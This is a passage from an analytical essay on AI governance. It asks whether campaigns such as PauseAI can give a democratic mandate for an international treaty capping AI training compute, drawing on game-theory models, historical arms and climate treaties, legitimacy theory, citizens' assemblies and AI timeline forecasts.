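Whether a mass movement would help depends on whom it brings into the debate. Voters choose between the treaty on offer and no treaty, so people who think no treaty would be harmless will reject almost any terms. Putnam observes that when an issue becomes politically prominent, it often draws in these people and shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. This is one reason diplomats like secrecy. Woodrow Wilson hoped publicity would have the opposite effect when he toured the country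 in 1919 to build support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it.

PauseAI can reply that its supporters think having no treaty would be a disaster, so adding them to the debate makes more agreements acceptable. That is true of its supporters, but a campaign loud enough to reach them would also reach people who work for AI companies, own shares in them or distrust China, and nobody knows which group would grow faster.

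### When would a state want a halt?

Critics of a moratorium often say that each government would cheat, because falling behind is worse than racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) tests this with a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. The paper assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would harm both states. Each state's choice depends on how bad its government thinks losing control would be, how far ahead one state is, and how much the winner gains.

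Suppose two evenly matched states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, and the winner of their race would take everything. By the model's formulas, each would pause if the other did, provided it thought losing control was at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. To pause while its rival raced, it would have to think losing control was nearly nine times as bad. Between these two thresholds, each state prefers a joint pause to a joint race but fears the other will cheat, so a treaty with inspections is most useful there. If the winner gained somewhat less, states would need less fear of losing control to prefer a joint pause.

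Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but the model doesn't depend on their view of the danger. A larger weakness is that it leaves out domestic politics, the second table in Putnam's account of international negotiation. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as one rational actor and admit that a president with an election to win may turn down a treaty that would serve the country. They also cite Biden's AI order as a sign that governments were becoming more afraid of losing control, although Trump had revoked it more than a year before they wrote.

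### What the draft agreement would require

The institute's draft has fifteen articles, modelled mostly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Every country is meant to join, but an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would hold the power. Both would have to agree before the Council acted, and either could veto decisions by the technical staff who run the system day to day. Other countries could join the Council later if its members accepted them.

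The limits go well beyond the ban on training above 10^24 operations:

- Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who wanted to use more than 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Within 120 days, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, into monitored buildings.
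- Governments would have to ban research that could lead towards superintelligence or make the limits harder to check.

Joining would also mean accepting rules that don't exist yet, because amendments take effect when the Council agrees on them. Other members may suggest changes, but the Council need not adopt them. Brazil's legislature could therefore ratify the treaty and later find the country bound by an amendment it had never seen. Brazil could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment first.

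The agreement would also affect countries that never joined. Members would deny them chips that could lead to superintelligence. If credible evidence showed that a country was trying to build one, any member could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The member would have to explain its reasons publicly as soon as security allowed, and the Council would review the action. This strains the usual rule that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The proposal relies instead on every state's right of self-defence, on the grounds that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. That argument depends heavily on the proposal's estimate of the danger, because few governments accept a right to bomb another country over a risk they consider speculative.

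The draft gives the public a very small role. It has articles on amendment and withdrawal but none on ratification. The researchers concede that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist, but they expect it to appear once people, including world leaders, understand the risk, and they recommend teaching the public more about AI. Their staged plan for reaching the full agreement starts with statements by heads of state and confidential exchanges between the two governments.

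The draft treaty is presented as one way to put the Statement on Superintelligence into practice. It has no end date, and its suggested conditions for lifting the limits include a long record of success in alignment research, expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. None of them is the public buy-in that the Statement requires. The draft is a sample text that negotiators would rewrite, and most treaties let each state decide how to consult its people. But the omission should matter to anyone who signed the Statement because of its promise about the public.

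### Four earlier attempts at restraint

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. No mass movement had asked for this. The decision followed an internal government review, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had pressed the case privately with his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah the year before, and Congress had held hearings, but most of the public anger concerned nerve gas and the use of chemicals in Vietnam. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Senate approved it without opposition in 1974, and it took effect in 1975.

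This is the best case for insider lobbying, but it was also unusually easy, since many officials doubted that the weapons were much use to a country with nuclear bombs, and no large industry depended on them. Nixon also had a long record as an anti-communist, so few people could call him weak. Presidents without that record have to bargain. *The Ratification Premium* finds that leaders with a reputation as doves can get round opposition at home by making deals with other elites. In 2010, for instance, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while he sought Republican votes for a new arms treaty with Russia, and the Senate approved the treaty.

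The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. More public support in America would not have prevented that. Given this history, the institute's draft is right to focus mainly on verification.

The Nuclear Freeze campaign had the mass mobilization and the votes that Nixon's decision lacked. It called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 close to a million people gathered in New York, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the freeze, and neither superpower adopted it.

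Scholars disagree about what the nuclear freeze campaign achieved. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against the bomb, credits the campaign with pushing Reagan to soften his language and take arms control seriously. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that it helped bring the administration into negotiations sooner than officials wanted. Others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, or to Reagan's own horror of nuclear war, which long predated the marches. In 1987 the two leaders agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, which in one respect went further than a freeze. The most plausible reading is that the campaign made it politically harder for Reagan to refuse to negotiate but had much less influence over the terms.

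The Freeze also had a clear public mandate by the standards of a national campaign, because millions of people had voted on a single question. But the votes didn't bind the president, who conducts foreign policy, and only Americans had cast them. When a few Muscovites founded an independent peace group in June 1982, the Soviet authorities detained members and put one of the founders in a psychiatric hospital.

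The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases, failed at Putnam's second table, domestic ratification, before negotiators had finished writing it. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel opposing any agreement that bound rich countries without binding developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. In December American negotiators accepted a 7% cut from 1990 levels, while China and India accepted no limits. The Clinton administration signed the treaty in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

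The Kyoto Protocol lacked the 67 Senate votes it needed, and the negotiators had known this for months. Public opinion wasn't the obstacle. Polls in the following years generally found more Americans in favour of joining than against, and the country had a large, well-organised environmental movement. An AI treaty that bound China from the start would meet the first half of the Byrd–Hagel objection. It would still face the second half, about harm to the American economy, because the institute's researchers accept that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI and hurt industry and financial markets.

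No worldwide treaty bans human cloning, so Da Rui and Fournes may have conceded too much when they accepted that governments had restricted it without a strong constituency. A 1998 European protocol bans it in the countries that joined, many other countries have passed their own laws, and United Nations talks ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration. The United States still has no federal ban. The restraint has held mainly because hardly anybody wants to clone people. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 88% of Americans said it was morally wrong.

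The precedents mostly support PauseAI's view that AI is different because the incentives to keep building it are so strong. Governments gave up biological weapons and cloning quietly, and lost little by doing so. Kyoto was expensive, and the United States backed out. But Kyoto also shows that an organised constituency may not be enough, and the nuclear Freeze campaign shows that even a movement with a million marchers and nine state votes may not get the treaty it asks for.

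### People who have no vote on the matter

Even if the Senate approved an AI treaty by 95 votes to 0, about 96% of the people it would affect would live outside the United States. Many of them cannot vote in a meaningful election, and others vote in countries that would have no real part in the negotiations.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane asked when an international body has the right to make rules. They reject the traditional answer that the consent of states is enough, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. They give much more weight to the consent of democratic states, but think it is also insufficient. Weak countries often have to join whatever the strong ones set up, officials in distant organisations are hard for any voter to control, and democracies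 tend to ignore foreigners. A world democracy would solve some of these problems, but they see no prospect of one.

Buchanan and Keohane instead propose what they call the Complex Standard. An international institution should have the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. It should not violate basic human rights, it should provide benefits that people could not get otherwise, and it should do roughly what it claims to do. It should also release enough information for outsiders such as journalists and campaign groups to check all this, and let them challenge its goals as well as its performance. They don't treat these criteria as a strict checklist. An institution might deserve support despite a serious fault if the alternative were grim enough and it had the means and will to correct the fault.

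China is the hardest case for the claim that drastic measures need a mass mandate. Its government could ratify a treaty in Putnam's sense, which does not require democracy, but its citizens could not freely organise for or against one. PauseAI, which is active on several continents, has no organised presence in Asia yet. Da Rui and Fournes cite evidence that the Chinese public is optimistic about AI in general and worried about catastrophe, but polls do even less to authorise a treaty in an authoritarian state than they do elsewhere. No treaty would work without China, so if every participating country needed a mass mandate, no effective treaty could be legitimate.

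Campaigners could answer that governments need a mandate only where people are free to give one. This is reasonable, but it weakens the moral version of their argument. If a cap may rightfully bind a Chinese engineer who had no say in it, because the treaty protects his life and treats him fairly, then the same reasons could justify binding an American who had no say. The best answer is that her government could have asked her. A global citizens' assembly might give Chinese citizens some voice, but it could not authorise anything on their behalf.

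People in small democracies have a different complaint. Kenyans can vote, but their government would have to choose between joining on American and Chinese terms and losing access to large AI clusters. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that consent given under this kind of pressure confers much legitimacy. They also point out that an institution can be thoroughly accountable to the wrong people, as the World Bank traditionally was to its biggest donors. The draft agreement would have the same fault, because its Council would set the budget, pay for it and appoint the director.

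Its secrecy would also make outside checks difficult. Inspectors would have to protect commercial and state secrets, and the director would decide whether the public needed to see detailed results. Some secrecy is unavoidable if the information could help someone build a dangerous model. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, for instance when negotiators posture for audiences at home, but they want a strong presumption in its favour. They also had in mind trade and environmental bodies, which generally don't use force. An institution that permits military strikes should surely meet a higher standard than theirs.

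Some kind of treaty would still be better than the present situation. Kenyans now have no say over whether American or Chinese companies build superintelligence, and if the danger is real they would die of it along with everyone else. The institute's researchers argue that without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the technology. A seat at a review conference every three years is better than that. Negotiators could also improve the draft without making it unworkable, by giving other regions places on the Council and by requiring members to ratify major amendments.

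Future generations cannot be consulted, though they have a great deal at stake either way. Extinction would prevent them from existing, while an unnecessary halt would leave them poorer and sicker than they might have been. Institutions can appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done since 2016, but the Welsh commissioner advises public bodies and cannot overrule them. A spokesperson would also have to guess whether people in 2100 would have preferred the risk or the delay.

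Some of these people will eventually be able to decide for themselves. A halt that lasted thirty years would bind adults who were not alive when it began. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties that set up international institutions, which would give each new generation of voters its own decision, at least in democracies. But the treaty could also collapse at each renewal. The institute's researchers made leaving difficult because they fear that one country's exit would restart the race.

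## Does mass mobilization create a mandate or only pressure?

The strictest campaigners hold that no government may cap computing power or halt AI development, alone or by treaty, until its people have authorised it. Even if they are right, they would still have to show that a movement can give that authorisation, and not only pressure officials into agreeing. A union of air traffic controllers can win a pay rise by closing a country's airports, but that does not mean voters approved it.

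### When support looks manufactured

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) makes the fullest case against trying to build a movement. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wants good AI safety policy but thinks a popular movement would make it less likely.

He starts with how politicians interpret activists. A legislator gains little from 5,000 voters who care intensely about AI, but she may take them as a sign that many more people feel the same way. That inference depends on how the 5,000 became involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator's staff assume each person who calls the office unprompted stands for 100 voters who agree but don't call. From 500 calls, they would estimate 50,000 voters. If they learn that a funded group recruited 400 of the callers, they would estimate only 10,000 from the other 100.

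The staff may stop trusting the other 100 callers too. Leicht says senior officials in the Trump administration already watch who funds AI safety groups and dismiss much of the advice they can trace to the big donors. If those donors paid for a movement as well, officials could treat every worried voter as part of it. He thinks the Senate dropped the proposed ban on state AI laws in July 2025 because senators believed the opposition was genuine and because the ban's supporters had no good answer to it.

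That example only partly supports him. Common Sense Media had led an organised campaign against the ban, and senators still took the opposition seriously. Senators may mind organisers less than he fears, at least when the organisers have an obvious constituency, such as parents.

AI safety groups pay to reach people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The industry spends more. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) puts the declared fundraising of Leading the Future, the network of political committees that opposed Alex Bores, at more than $75 million. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in total by mid-2026, and volunteers do most of its work. But its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told potential donors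 that he was more than 80% confident of building a large movement within two years if they gave him ten times as much, a claim that opponents could use against the movement.

When a reader complained that no small group in San Francisco should decide who hears about the danger, Leicht replied that he welcomed anyone who wanted to engage, but he objected to people building that engagement strategically. The two are hard to separate, because nearly every successful movement had organisers and money. The British abolitionists had a committee, a publisher and wealthy backers, and the hundreds of thousands of people who signed their petitions were still sincere.

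Suspicion that a campaign was manufactured also weakens a claim of public pressure much more than a claim to a mandate. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million to get a data privacy law onto California's ballot. He collected more than 600,000 signatures, and the legislature passed its own privacy law within a week so that he would withdraw the measure. Two years later he put a stronger version on the ballot, and 56% of voters approved it. The 2018 law was a response to pressure, and a sceptic could fairly question whether that pressure came from the public. In 2020 it no longer mattered who had paid for the signatures, because voters could have rejected the measure.

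Even a very large protest isn't equivalent to a vote. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months. If that growth continued from the 300 people who marched in London in February 2026, a march would draw a million people around the end of 2032, still only about 1.5% of the British population.

### A demand that stays the same

Leicht also objects that movements hold on to their demands while good AI policy keeps changing. Supporters judge a campaign by whether it wins what they joined for, so a change of demand feels like betrayal. In 2025 he thought that a movement formed around a halt at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around a limit of 10^25 operations, would already have an unworkable demand. A year later, Sanders and Casar put the 10^25 figure in their bill. Either Leicht was wrong about that number,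 or his prediction that campaigns get stuck on outdated numbers is coming true.

Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their supporters because everyone can count the deaths. Campaigners on AI have no comparable way to show that the risk of extinction has fallen, and some apparent victories might even raise it. For example, a campaign could see it as a success if companies stopped releasing their strongest models and used them only in-house. But Leicht points out in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026) that the worst scenarios involve exactly those models, which thieves could steal or the company could lose control of.

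PauseAI has a single demand because, its leaders say, a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. It asks for a pause and leaves the drafting to policy organisations. That is sensible, and it protects supporters from having the demand changed every year. But the leaders also call the pause an instrument that they would give up for a better one. Fournes told readers of PauseAI's 2026 essay that the group's real product is a large body of people who understand catastrophic risk, and that these people would help a range of good policies, including red lines and an international AI agency.

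This makes sense as a plan for influence, because a constituency that can support only one policy is of little use once negotiations begin. But it fails as an account of a mandate, because people who signed up for a pause have not authorised an agency that licenses further development, and some would hate it. If governments settled on the agency, they could say they had responded to public pressure, but not that they were doing what the public had asked.

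Leicht thinks officials would exploit this gap. The harder it is to connect a particular law with what a movement wants, the easier it is to satisfy the movement with a law that sounds similar but does less.

### Who steers the movement?

Few people will march over an argument about loss of control, so Leicht expects a mass movement to draw on anger about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies in general. He expects these causes to replace loss of control as the movement's focus because they are easier to campaign on.

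A reader who replied to PauseAI's essay favoured a campaign to stop AI but passed on a harsher version of this worry from a private discussion. On this view, the campaigners are building political will but are not very skilled politicians, so more skilled ones will take control of it. The reader cited the Interstate Commerce Commission as a precedent. Congress created it in 1887 to protect the public from railway companies, but some historians think the railways came to use it against their competitors. In the AI version, the public demands a halt, but the leading companies set up a safety consortium, win seats on the panel that decides which research is allowed, and act as a cartel, blocking their rivals while continuing their own work as "safety research".

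Another reader answered that any attempt at regulation runs this risk, including a quiet one, and that even a captured regulator might slow the race. That is a fair reply to someone who wants no regulation at all. It is weaker against someone who prefers private negotiation, because anyone can claim to speak for an angry public, while a private coalition is harder for outsiders to take over.

PauseAI's main protection is its structure. Every national chapter accepts founding documents that cover the mission, values, public positions and rules of conduct, and may add to them but not contradict them. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke, and they pass important press requests to a central communications director. PauseAI also relies on alert members. When one volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies, a colleague who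 had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them for greenwashing.

A charter like this can stop a chapter from drifting, but it can't stop a senator from citing public anger at AI in support of a bill that PauseAI detests. It also makes PauseAI a less reliable guide to public opinion. The group's chief executive currently reports to a board, and senior volunteers advise through a council. That is a good way to run a campaign, but people who must keep to a fixed message can't also be a sample of what the public wants.

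The February 2026 march in London ended with what the organisers called a citizens' assembly. PauseAI's essay reported that people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". One participant, however, remembered that tables of about eight people listed their concerns, somebody read out a combined list, and nobody seemed to change their mind. The organising groups had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. Both accounts come from people who support PauseAI's aims, so the discrepancy is probably honest confusion, but these conflicting accounts are a poor basis for saying what those people had agreed to.

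PauseAI makes non-violence a strict rule and refuses to work with anyone who advocates violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. Transformer reports that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation. It had good practical reasons to do so, since Leicht argues that moderate protest groups benefit from radical ones only when the public can tell them apart. There is also a reason of principle to reject violence, because legislators who vote for a halt out of fear of being attacked haven't consented to it, and neither have their voters.

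Nonpartisanship also matters to a mandate, because a measure that only one party's voters support will look imposed to the other half of the country. PauseAI therefore chooses language and partners that it hopes people across the mainstream will accept. It is doubtful that campaigners in the United States can stay nonpartisan now that Sanders is the best-known sponsor of a ban.

### What pressure does to companies

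Some protesters target companies instead of governments. In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued that public pressure would make companies spend their effort on looking good. Companies would favor work the public could appreciate over the most useful safety research, which is technical and hard to explain. At the extreme, publicity and compliance staff would replace the safety teams.

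The researcher expected governments to make the same mistake, and compared it to environmental policy, where they banned plastic straws and opposed nuclear power. The researcher imagined the public turning against RLHF, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Regulators then burden RLHF so heavily that companies let AI systems improve themselves instead, which the researcher thought much more dangerous.

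The researcher opposed public pressure, while granting that it would get more done and calling this a huge advantage. The post offered no data on how companies respond to pressure, and its author worked for one of them. The author also assumed that companies left to themselves mostly do what is useful, although they already have investors and customers to impress.

The objection about appearances is stronger against vague demands, such as a general call for "safe AI", than against a compute cap. A company can easily look safer without being safer, but it would struggle to pretend it had stopped a training run that inspectors can detect.

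Another point in the same post is harder to answer. The researcher wanted a conditional pause like Hubinger's, which only a dangerous model would trigger, but guessed that a public campaign can get across only about five words. That is enough for "Pause AI" but not for the conditional version. If most supporters have heard only the slogan, a government can claim their support for it, but they have not expressed a view on when a halt should start, whom it should cover or how it should end.

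### Joining over jobs or electricity bills

Campaigners have good evidence that extinction is a poor recruiting message. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI and then had chances to act. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

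Many organisers have concluded that a mass movement on AI risk should also appeal to people's more immediate concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that mobilising people around everyday concerns will create "policy demand" for structural measures on AI. Waging Nonviolence (2025) proposes a movement that links the Hollywood writers' strike and wrongful arrests by biased algorithms to insiders' warnings about extinction. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that extinction was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

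A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Volunteers there still keep their message to politicians on extinction, so politicians hear a message that about half the members might not have chosen.

People can authorise the same policy for different reasons. In 2005, some Swiss farmers voted for a moratorium on genetically modified crops because they hoped to sell their produce as GM-free, and some shoppers voted for it because they feared for their health. The moratorium bound the country despite their different reasons. So someone who joined a movement over her electricity bill can authorise a treaty against superintelligence, as long as she knows what the treaty would do and supports it.

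The trouble is that the different complaints about AI lead to different measures.

| Why someone joined | What would satisfy them | What a cap on training would do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Developers pay for the power lines and plants they need | Some relief, if companies built fewer data centres |
| Job losses | Limits on replacing workers, or compensation | Little, since employers could go on using existing models |
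| Chatbots that harm children | Age limits and safer products | Almost nothing |
| A few companies with too much power | Higher taxes, antitrust action or public ownership | Possibly harm, by protecting the companies already ahead |
| Fear of extinction | A halt before anyone builds superintelligence | Most of what they asked for |

Leicht makes a similar argument in ChinaTalk. If unemployment reached 10%, he expects voters to demand a halt to the *use* of AI at work, because its sudden spread would frighten them. Governments could severely restrict AI agents without slowing the development of stronger ones. A coalition of everyone who dislikes AI might therefore agree on a pause but disagree about what to pause.

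A legislator could test how much support she has for a halt by asking who would still back it if the original complaint went away. If a company offered to pay everybody's electricity bills, for example, the remaining supporters would want the halt itself, not just lower bills.

Coalitions can also ask their members directly what they support. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) describes a new group in Pittsburgh that wants a treaty between the United States and China. The group includes two unions with about 1,000 people each, an effective altruism group and the Pitt Democrats. A union's leaders can add its name to the coalition, but its members have endorsed the treaty only if someone asked them about it. A vote in the two unions would be small, but it would show whether their roughly 2,000 members support the treaty.

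Britain's Online Safety Act offers some support for campaigning on a narrower issue to win broader regulation. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned about the harmful content that Instagram had shown her, and a coroner later found that online content had contributed to her death. The Act, passed in 2023, covers far more than the harm that began the campaign, and an elected legislature debated and approved all of it. But more than half a million people have since signed a petition to repeal it, and many of them object to age checks that apply to adults. Supporting the protection of children evidently did not commit people to supporting everything else in the Act.

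Leicht would prefer several narrow organisations to one broad movement: artists who campaign on copyright, workers on jobs, and groups such as Encode, which began with young people and has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Each would speak for its own members about something they know, which avoids misrepresenting anybody. But the groups would make separate demands, and none would demand a compute cap.

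### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics of the extinction message fear that dramatic warnings will distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If they are right, a movement that campaigned on both issues would weaken one cause as it strengthened the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

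The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content differed. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, and some also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

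In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. That concern rose slightly in the February 2024 experiment. In May, ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The June experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Regardless of the headlines, people thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones.

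This is somewhat reassuring for campaigners, since it suggests that a speaker can warn about extinction at a rally about jobs without making the audience care less about jobs. But the effect was modest, participants gave their ratings straight after a single exposure to headlines, and the main results measure beliefs about risks, not whether anyone wanted a halt. Organisers who recruit over jobs are also counting on people who join over jobs to become worried about extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi's finding about extinction headlines can't show whether that happens.

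### Asking the public directly

A movement can still press for a process that does give a mandate, as the Swiss campaigners did. The main options are referendums, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls.

A referendum has the clearest claim to authorise a cap, but it can be a bad way to make a complicated decision, because voters can't amend the text and many will have spent only a few minutes on it. The United States also has no national referendum. Local ones can be held readily, as the data centre votes show, and in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, citizens can put a law on the state ballot. A cap on training passed that way would have a real mandate, but only in California, and the companies could train their models in another state.

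Citizens' assemblies give people time to study a question before they decide on it. Organisers choose members by lot, usually so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. Over several weekends, the members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge began considering abortion in late 2016 and recommended much more liberal rules than most politicians had expected. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

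A deliberative poll starts the same way, but the participants don't make a joint recommendation. The organisers survey a random sample, let its members learn about the issue and discuss it, and survey them again. The change in their answers is an estimate of how the whole public's views would change if everyone had the same chance.

AI companies have tried several ways of consulting the public. In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a Community Forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in small online groups. Two later forums, with more than 1,000 people each, discussed how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting principles, and it was less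 biased in some respects than a model trained on the company's own. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles in a released model. OpenAI's public input programme paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale for judging how much power these exercises gave the public. At the lowest level, the authority decides alone. At the second, a public process advises the authority, which can ignore the advice. At the third, the public's decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules fixed in advance, and at the fourth, the authority has no veto. At the fifth, a binding process starts automatically when a certain condition occurs. At the highest level, the public also controls when and how such processes happen.

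Ovadya and colleagues put both Meta's AI forums and Anthropic's principles on the lowest level above unilateral control. Two of the researchers worked for Meta, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. The companies also chose the questions. Meta asked how chatbots should behave and Anthropic asked what principles a model should follow, but neither asked whether to build the next model.

At the upper levels of the scale, a law might cap compute and require an assembly chosen by lot to meet whenever a company applied to exceed the cap. The assembly's answer would bind the regulator. Ovadya and colleagues would want to see the process working well before it had that power, since a badly designed assembly can make a bad decision binding.

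### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised OpenAI's programme, has the most ambitious plan. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a call for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI immediately. Landemore noticed that the public appeared in it only as a beneficiary. In Noema that August, she proposed a three-tier consultation, with each tier running at a different speed because nobody knows how much time there is.

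Within months, the big AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a short draft, broken down by region to keep disagreements visible. People would then discuss and correct the draft with one another in a slower online deliberation, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The draft would still be available if time ran out before the later steps were finished.

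She doesn't claim the result would be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for violating. She also accepts that AI models are not neutral summarisers. When *The Economist* compared 25 of them with the World Values Survey, some were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. Using several models that argue with each other would leave a record for critics to check, though a few companies would still control all the models.

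The chatbot stage could be very useful for finding out what people think, but it would be a strange way to authorise a halt. People who refuse to use AI would be missing from the sample, and they are surely more likely than average to want a halt, so the results would be biased in favour of the companies asking the questions. The question "what should AI never do?" is also not about any particular cap or treaty. Only the referendums in the final stage could give a government a mandate in the strict sense, and Landemore treats them as desirable but optional.

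### The people who took no part

Even a well-run assembly has trouble representing the people outside it. Cristina Lafont objects that members stop thinking as the public does once they have studied the subject, and her objection applies fully to the AI proposals. Sampling error is also a problem. If 100 people chosen by lot split 55 to 45 in favour of a moratorium, the margin of error is about ten points, so another hundred might easily have voted against it. With 1,000 people the margin falls to about three points, but that is too many people to deliberate as a single group.

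Legislators are also a small group, but voters can remove them. Members of a citizens' assembly return to private life when it ends, and nobody can punish them for a bad recommendation.

A citizens' assembly can strongly favor a proposal that most voters oppose. In 2007, 103 Ontario citizens chosen by lot recommended a new voting system for the province by 94 votes to 8, after months of study. That October, 63% of voters rejected it in a referendum, though many knew little about the proposal or the assembly. If the Ontario government had simply enacted the recommendation, it would have imposed a system that most voters went on to reject.

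Ovadya and colleagues' tests are meant to catch this failure. The tests cover whether outsiders can understand and check how an assembly reached its decision, whether the wider public knows the assembly exists, and whether people accept its result. An assembly on superintelligence would find each of these tests hard to meet, since some of the evidence is technical and some is secret.

Ireland avoided Ontario's result partly because the assembly was only one part of a long public argument. The country had been arguing about the subject since 1983, and nineteen months passed between the assembly's first meeting and the vote. Campaigners on both sides were already well organised, a parliamentary committee took up the recommendations, and voters made the final decision. Mobilization made sure that people who had not attended the assembly heard the arguments before they voted, which neither the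 assembly nor the ballot could do alone. AI campaigners could do the same, though a public debate would give their opponents the same opportunity.

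## What if there is no time to win a mandate?

Ireland took nineteen months to get from its citizens' assembly to its abortion referendum, even after decades of argument. People who expect superintelligence within a year or two think there is no time for a similar process. If they are right, governments may have to choose between acting without a mandate and not acting at all.

### The forecast and the political calendar

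The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts to improve itself rapidly during 2027. On 10 November 2026, six of its members forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

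Their main evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI would be speeding up progress to roughly 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the forecasters had put the chance of this below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

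The forecast could be wrong by years. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. The forecasters have also changed their minds a lot in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved. In November they decided that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. If a government waits for the forecasters to settle on a date, the AI might arrive before they do.

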